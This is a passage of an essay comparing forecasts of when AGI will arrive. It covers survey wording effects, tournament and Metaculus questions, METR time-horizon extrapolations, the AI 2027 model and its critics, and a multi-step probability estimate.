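The format of the answer also affects the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. For machines that can do every task, the forecasts reached a 50% chance at 17 years in the first format and 34 years in the second. The published date of 2047 gives the two formats equal weight.

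Adamczewski's tables of the raw answers show the effect without any curve fitting. These are the median responses:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
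| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

The median respondent who gave years saw a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, while the median respondent who gave probabilities put that chance at 30%. One plausible reason is that anyone who has to name the year when the chance reaches 90% must accept that the milestone will probably arrive. Someone giving probabilities can answer 0%, as at least half of them did for full automation within ten years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate.

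The two formats gave answers 17 years apart in 2023, which is more than the 13 years by which the forecast for tasks moved between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. That movement still seems real, because both rounds used the same two formats in the same way. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years from 2022 with the formats combined. The surveys are therefore better evidence of a shift toward earlier dates than of the dates researchers expected.

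The format of a question can have a far larger effect on estimates of very small probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold between two ways of asking. They were much lower when the researchers first gave examples of the odds of unlikely events. An effect that large seems unlikely for AGI, since few respondents think the chance of AGI within several decades is close to zero.

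### What does Nick Bostrom's verdict add?

Specifying who or what will settle a question is one way to stop people from reading its milestone differently. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used both a set of tests and a named judge in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts and discussed them in teams (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for good explanations. Only some of them answered the AGI questions.

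In one question, they forecast when a single *advanced AI* system would be able to do all of the following:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person;
- answer questions in many fields of expertise;
- solve programming problems of the kind that employers set in job interviews;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from at most 100 hours of play.

In the other, they gave the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote the book *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. The median answers were:

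| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 87% |
| Number answering | 27 to 34 | 12 to 24 | 5 to 9 |

Using Bostrom as the judge means that nobody has to agree on a definition of AGI, and the question can still have a clear answer. But the forecast then concerns what he will say as well as what AI can do:

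P(he affirms it) = P(AGI) × P(he affirms it, given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(he affirms it, given no AGI).

The man whose verdict settles the question might set a higher standard than the forecaster, wait years before giving it, or be wrong. He was born in 1973 and would be 127 in 2100, so a forecast of 74.8% for that year makes sense only if he gives his verdict long before then or someone else can replace him.

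The complication makes little difference for 2030. A forecaster who sees a 1% chance that Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, and a 60% chance that he will have said so if it does, can give AGI itself at most a 1.7% chance. To give AGI a 10% chance, the forecaster would have to think Bostrom had at most a 10% chance of saying so if it existed. The superforecasters evidently thought in 2022 that AGI by 2030 was very unlikely.

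The two questions give different results for later dates. A straight line between the superforecasters' answers for 2050 and 2100 reaches 50% for Bostrom's verdict at about 2077, 17 years after their date for advanced AI. These answers are compatible because a system could pass all four tests without convincing Bostrom.

### Metaculus's two sets of tests

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, has two questions about AGI that depend on tests. The less demanding one is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). It requires a "single unified software system" (Metaculus, 2023), so a developer can't use a different program for each test. The system must pass a fairly easy Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn to play the video game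 Montezuma's Revenge.

The stronger question has a harder Turing test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction-market copy of the question, describes a two-hour test in which participants can send images and audio files as well as text. The system must also answer exam questions in many subjects, solve interview-level programming problems and direct a robot to assemble a model car from the car's instructions.

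The median forecasts for the two questions used to be far apart:

| Date of forecast | Weaker question | Stronger question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | about 12 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | under 6 years |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | about 3 years |

Over almost four years, the forecast date for the weaker question has barely changed, while the date for the stronger one has moved about ten years earlier. Forecasters on Metaculus now seem to expect the stronger milestone soon after the weaker one. The choice of milestone therefore makes little difference to a forecast of AGI by 2050. It makes a large difference to a forecast for the end of 2027, because the weaker milestone has a better than even chance of being reached by then and the stronger one does not.

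The weaker question was still open in July 2026, although some people had been saying since 2023 that AGI had arrived. The middle half of Metaculus's forecast ran from September 2026 to November 2029, so forecasters gave about a one-in-four chance that someone would meet the conditions within about two months. Part of the delay may have little to do with ability, since a system could have all the required abilities for some time before anyone demonstrated them together. Someone has to devise, test and publicly announce the system, and AI companies have no obvious commercial reason to measure how quickly their best model can learn a video game from 1984.

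A test also measures only what its author thought indicated general intelligence. A forecaster in 2020 could reasonably have assumed that a program with all four of the weaker question's abilities could also do much else. If developers can now train a system specifically to pass, the question will have a clear answer, but that answer may be little evidence of whether the system could do most people's jobs.

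### Three scenarios and a share of the vote

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys a large group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the results, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

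Bouchard (2025) pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that the respondents had answered a different question. They had forecast what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as "best matching" the progress made by then.

The first concerned the choice of scenarios. Respondents had no option slower than the "slow" scenario, in which AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considered this scenario close to AGI, if not AGI already, and worried that calling it "slow" would lead respondents to expect more progress.

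A scenario can be the best match without coming true. If AI stopped improving in 2026, "slow progress" would be the best of the three descriptions even if no robot ever loaded a dishwasher. A 28% chance that the slow scenario matches best therefore does not mean there is a 28% chance that the events in it will happen. Similarly, the rapid scenario could be the best match even if AI had cured no cancers.

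Bouchard's last criticism was that a share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, which could easily be 90%. Suppose that a respondent gives rapid progress a probability p. If progress is rapid, the respondent expects a share a of the panel to choose that scenario, and if it isn't, a share b. The expected share is

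pa + (1 − p)b.

An average answer of 23% could therefore reflect quite different beliefs:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it otherwise | Probability of rapid progress implied by an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 80% | 15% | 12% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The answer equals the probability if the panel is certain to be unanimous and right. Otherwise, the two match only by coincidence. Some respondents may also have missed the distinction and given their own probability of rapid progress, in which case the average mixes answers to two questions.

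Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied in a personal capacity and defended most of the design. Murphy argued that the panellists could understand "best matching", which covers progress slower than the slow scenario, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. The question was not meant to cover extreme possibilities, which other questions were better suited to. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. Asking about the panel's future choice also let the institute reward accurate forecasts, which it couldn't easily do for a matter of opinion such as whether progress had been "rapid".

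Murphy accepted that the results needed the words "best matching" but still thought they could be presented as probabilities. By early December 2025 the institute had gone further and revised the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. This corrects the description of the result, but nobody can recover the probabilities that respondents would have given if asked directly. Bouchard's worry about the slow scenario is also unresolved, because only a second version of the question, with a slower option, could show whether the wording influenced the answers.

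A later question avoided the problem with vote shares because it concerned an event that either happens or doesn't, and so can have a probability. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that, between April and May 2026, panellists gave the probability that *more than half* of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it did happen, the median expert expected it by 2050, and the median superforecaster by 2047.

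Readers can easily overlook that the 2050 date assumes AGI will happen at all. The experts gave an 80% chance that it ever happens and a 50% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2050, which makes the overall chance by 2050 40%. Their other answers put the overall chance at about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians that may belong to different people. Someone who remembers only that experts expect AGI by 2050 will be about seven years too early, even though the institute reported the question correctly.

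### Different events, different people or inconsistent answers?

Some disagreements over dates arise because people are forecasting different events, but not all do. Hadshar ranks the tests for advanced AI in the 2022 tournament as harder than those in Metaculus's weaker question and easier than those in its stronger one. When the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians were 2028 for the weaker question and 2040 for the stronger. If the wording were the only difference, the tournament's date should have fallen between them. The superforecasters' median was 2060, so at least 20 years of the gap came from who was answering or how they reached their answers. Sarma and colleagues similarly find that people with the same training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

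Discussion doesn't always make forecasts converge, either. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers to the question about Bostrom shrank by 42%, while the AI experts' spread tripled. But there were only five AI experts, so one person changing their answer could have had a large effect.

A survey after the tournament lets us compare answers from the same people. The 78 superforecasters who responded gave a median 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that transformed the world just as profoundly. This is compatible with a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, because a program could pass the four tests and still be unable to replace a nurse. It is also compatible with a 21% chance that Bostrom would judge by 2050 that AGI exists, if he might recognise AGI before it could replace most workers.

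Other answers are harder to reconcile. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but 38% agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among the experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps. Some respondents may have had a looser idea of AGI in mind when they agreed with the statement, and others probably hadn't compared their two answers.

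The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that by 2070 the world economy would have a year in which output was more than 15% above its previous peak, but only a 3% chance that this would happen by 2100. Different definitions can't explain this, because the milestone is the same in both questions. Anything that has happened by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the probability for 2100 should be at least as high. The median couldn't have fallen if the same 78 people had all answered consistently. The difference is less than one percentage point, and a few careless answers could have caused it, but it shows that even people with excellent forecasting records don't always check one answer against another.

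AI Impacts could find out how much of its 69-year gap comes from such oversights by showing some respondents both wordings and asking them to explain any difference between their answers. Those who think machines will be able to do every task long before they can do every occupation could keep both dates and give their reasons. Others might realise that their two forecasts conflict, as Seymour Fox did when Kahneman questioned him about the textbook.

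## Do forecasts built on trends in AI progress avoid these judgements?

The most prominent forecasts of 2025 and 2026 use evidence that Davidson's isolated forecaster doesn't have. They extrapolate recent growth in a measure of AI capability to estimate when it will reach a level that counts as AGI, or as a step towards it. The forecaster has to choose the measure, the period of past data, the curve and the level, instead of a class of past technologies, a first-trial probability and a date from which to count failures.

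### What a time horizon measures

Many of these forecasts rely on the *time horizon*, a measure from the research organisation METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed it as a way to express AI's abilities in human terms. METR pays skilled professionals to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a fitted curve then relates the agent's chance of success to the time t that a person needs. It has the form

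P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are by how long they take people, not how long an AI can work alone. The 12 hours that Huxiu reported for GPT-6 Astra should therefore be the time a person would need, and the model would probably finish much sooner. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

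*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. A working week is more than three times Huxiu's figure for GPT-6 Astra. METR's earlier tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the new set includes much longer tasks.

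### From a horizon to a date

The time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Huxiu's figure for Astra at 80% success was 70 minutes, about a tenth of its figure at 50%. At the current rate of growth, the 80% horizon would take a year to reach the 50% figure. If both figures come from one curve of the form above, the horizon at 99% success would be about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so a stricter standard seems to delay a milestone without changing the speed of progress.

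The relevance of the tasks matters much as the relevance of a reference class does. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the result. Most jobs are messier, and METR expects time horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it acknowledged that this slightly changed what it was estimating.

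AI models have done less well in tests of less tidy work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) reports that METR-style horizons at 80% success were 33 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure for Google.

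A constant gap of a factor of 33 would delay the forecast by only five doublings, or about 18 months at the current rate. But Naam argues that the gap is widening. If so, the real-world horizon is growing more slowly, and a fixed delay would not correct the forecast.

Errors in the time horizon itself have a fairly small effect on these forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human completion times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size would move the forecast date of a milestone by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

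The doubling time depends much more on which years the forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Recent data may describe current training methods better, but the longer record includes more changes of method. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, attributed the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, and expected the pace to slow again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figures don't yet show a slowdown.

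Finally, the forecaster must decide how long a horizon is long enough. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lowered its estimate of the horizon this would require from three years to one, and its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5.

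The effect of these changes is easy to work out. Suppose that the horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and that a working year has 2,000 hours. A one-year horizon is then 5.6 doublings away, and a three-year horizon is 7.2 doublings away:

| Required horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
| Three working years | early 2029 | around the start of 2030 |

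Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about 17 months. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% would delay every date in the table by 13 to 19 months, if Huxiu's tenfold ratio still holds. These differences are small compared with the centuries that separate some reference classes, but only because every entry assumes that steady growth on METR's tasks will lead to the milestone.

### The *AI 2027* curve

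*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the authors' median forecasts were later than the scenario's dates. The accompanying timelines model forecast the arrival of the *superhuman coder*, which AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* defines as a system that can do the best human coder's job in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

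The model used two methods. One extended the trend in METR's time horizons to a level that seemed sufficient for a superhuman coder. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a research engineering benchmark, then added time for the gaps between the benchmark and real work.

The horizon method gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

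T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months.

With T = 6, ten doublings take 39 months, compared with 60 if the doubling time stayed constant, and twenty take 53 instead of 120. A milestone that requires any finite number of doublings is reached within 60 months, because the horizon becomes infinite after 60 months. That date is the same whether the horizon starts at one minute or one day.

This curve was a main target of a long critique by the pseudonymous writer titotal, who argued that neither past data nor the authors' arguments justified it and that many of the model's other inputs came from judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, considered the critique high-quality and noted that titotal had given the original authors a chance to respond. METR's comparison also gives the curve little support, since steady exponential growth fitted the data from 2019 to March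 2025 much better than a curve that reaches infinity.

Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, agreed to make several changes. The authors expect the curve to bend upwards mainly because an AI able to do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. That is a fair point about the curve's eventual shape if such an AI is ever built, but it doesn't indicate when the bend begins or how sharp it is.

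In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A period of fast growth in time horizons may partly reflect progress through a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

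The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on time horizons. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the group calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs." But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to their coding milestone, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies. This measure is closer to the milestone, but it depends on the engineers' own estimates, and forecasters still have to decide how large a speed-up is enough.

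### The forecasts of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

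All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless progress is deliberately and substantially slowed. They give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The biggest influence on the new forecasts was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, which is roughly 2^0.8. They then estimated when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive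 in several ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste" in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that researchers and engineers report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up gained per point on Epoch AI's capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

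The agreement between these dates is weaker support than it looks, because most of the methods draw on the same recent acceleration at Anthropic. The last method also discards nearly all of the model's runs. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore depends on a combination of assumptions that had seemed unlikely, and it moves later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

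The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and METR warns that much of the redacted material has several plausible interpretations.

Whether progress is ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they thought the figure was closer to 75%. The November estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

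### How much do Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree?

Other forecasters who know about this evidence still expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. That is 13 years after the AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher, but earlier than 2047, the date that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for machines able to do every task.

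Much of the 13-year gap could come from the difference between the milestones, since full automation includes physical work. Someone could expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and full automation in 2040 without contradiction.

In a more comparable forecast, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. The AI Futures Project gives a similar milestone a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, a year earlier. Erdil's figure requires an intelligence explosion and the AI Futures Project assumes no major deliberate slowdown, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap, so this part of the disagreement is about what will happen.

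Faster research may run short of computing power for experiments. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the twofold speed-up rules out the view that more research labour makes little difference without more computing power, though a shortage could still begin to matter later. He therefore now thinks earlier automation of AI research is much more likely, but an intelligence explosion only somewhat more likely. Even without an explosion, he expects automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

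### Ten steps and a 0.4% chance

A forecaster can also split the question into steps. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which they wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Their definition is strict. It requires AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. This includes physical work, so they count robots and the mass production of chips among the requirements:

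| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
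| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply the probabilities of ten steps to get 0.4%. They could draw on a separate record for each step, such as how often wars and pandemics occur. This means they don't need a single reference class that resembles AGI as a whole, but they have to choose one for each step, and the right class for inventing the algorithms is hardly clearer than the right class for AGI.

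The definition of AGI accounts for part of the low result. Davidson's definition doesn't require robots or mass production, and removing those two steps raises the product from 0.4% to 1.4%.

A common objection to estimates that multiply the probabilities of several steps is that they commit what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, based on six hurdles with roughly even odds at each. But a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth is better than even. Similarly, software that learned faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour could help design robots and chip factories, making those later steps more likely. Splitting an event into steps can also leave out other ways it could happen.

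Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can reply that each of their figures already assumes success at the earlier steps, so multiplying them is valid. A critic would then have to argue that some of the figures are too low. Small changes to them have a large combined effect. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 58%, and if it were 80%, their product would be 11%.

Progress since 2023 is most relevant to the first two steps. Neither is clearly complete, but treating both as certain raises the product to only 1.7%. Also assuming that the cost of running AGI is no longer an obstacle raises it to 10%, or 38% under Davidson's definition. Someone convinced by METR's evidence could therefore still think that robots, chip production and political disruption make AGI in the strict sense unlikely by 2043.

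### Does trend evidence make the prior irrelevant?

Trend forecasts have a practical advantage over those based on reference classes because forecasters learn about their mistakes sooner. Davidson's isolated forecaster, for example, learns only that another year has passed without AGI. In January 2026 Cotra predicted from trends that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra judged the forecast much too low in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The measurement was rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra could begin to correct the forecast within two months.

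It is tempting to conclude that Davidson's 8% for 2036 no longer matters. Bayes' rule shows when that would be true. The forecaster converts the prior to odds and multiplies them by how much more likely the evidence is if AGI will arrive by the end of 2036 than if it won't. The next table starts from the calendar-year estimates for the end of 2026:

| First-trial probability | Before trend evidence | Evidence 10 times as likely | 50 times as likely | 1,000 times as likely |
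|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 9% | 32% | 90% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 21% | 57% | 96% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 37% | 75% | 98% |

If the evidence is 1,000 times as likely in futures with AGI by 2036 as in futures without it, the prior hardly matters. But this requires that progress like that of 2026 would occur in at most one in a thousand of the possible futures without AGI by 2036. Erdil forecasts roughly such a future, in which AI improves quickly but full automation does not come until 2040 or later. A factor of 10 or 50 is easier to defend, and with either one the choice of first-trial probability still changes the answer by a factor of two to four.

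Past cases are also relevant to whether a trend will continue. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, but the cruising speed of airliners rose until the 1960s and has hardly changed since. METR's horizon has doubled about 16 times since 2019, when it was a few seconds. If each doubling counts as a trial in which the trend could have ended, Laplace's rule gives a 26% chance that it ends within the next six doublings, roughly the number needed to reach a working year. This is probably too pessimistic, because the rule starts from an even chance that the trend ends at the first doubling. Starting from a one-in-ten chance gives 19%.
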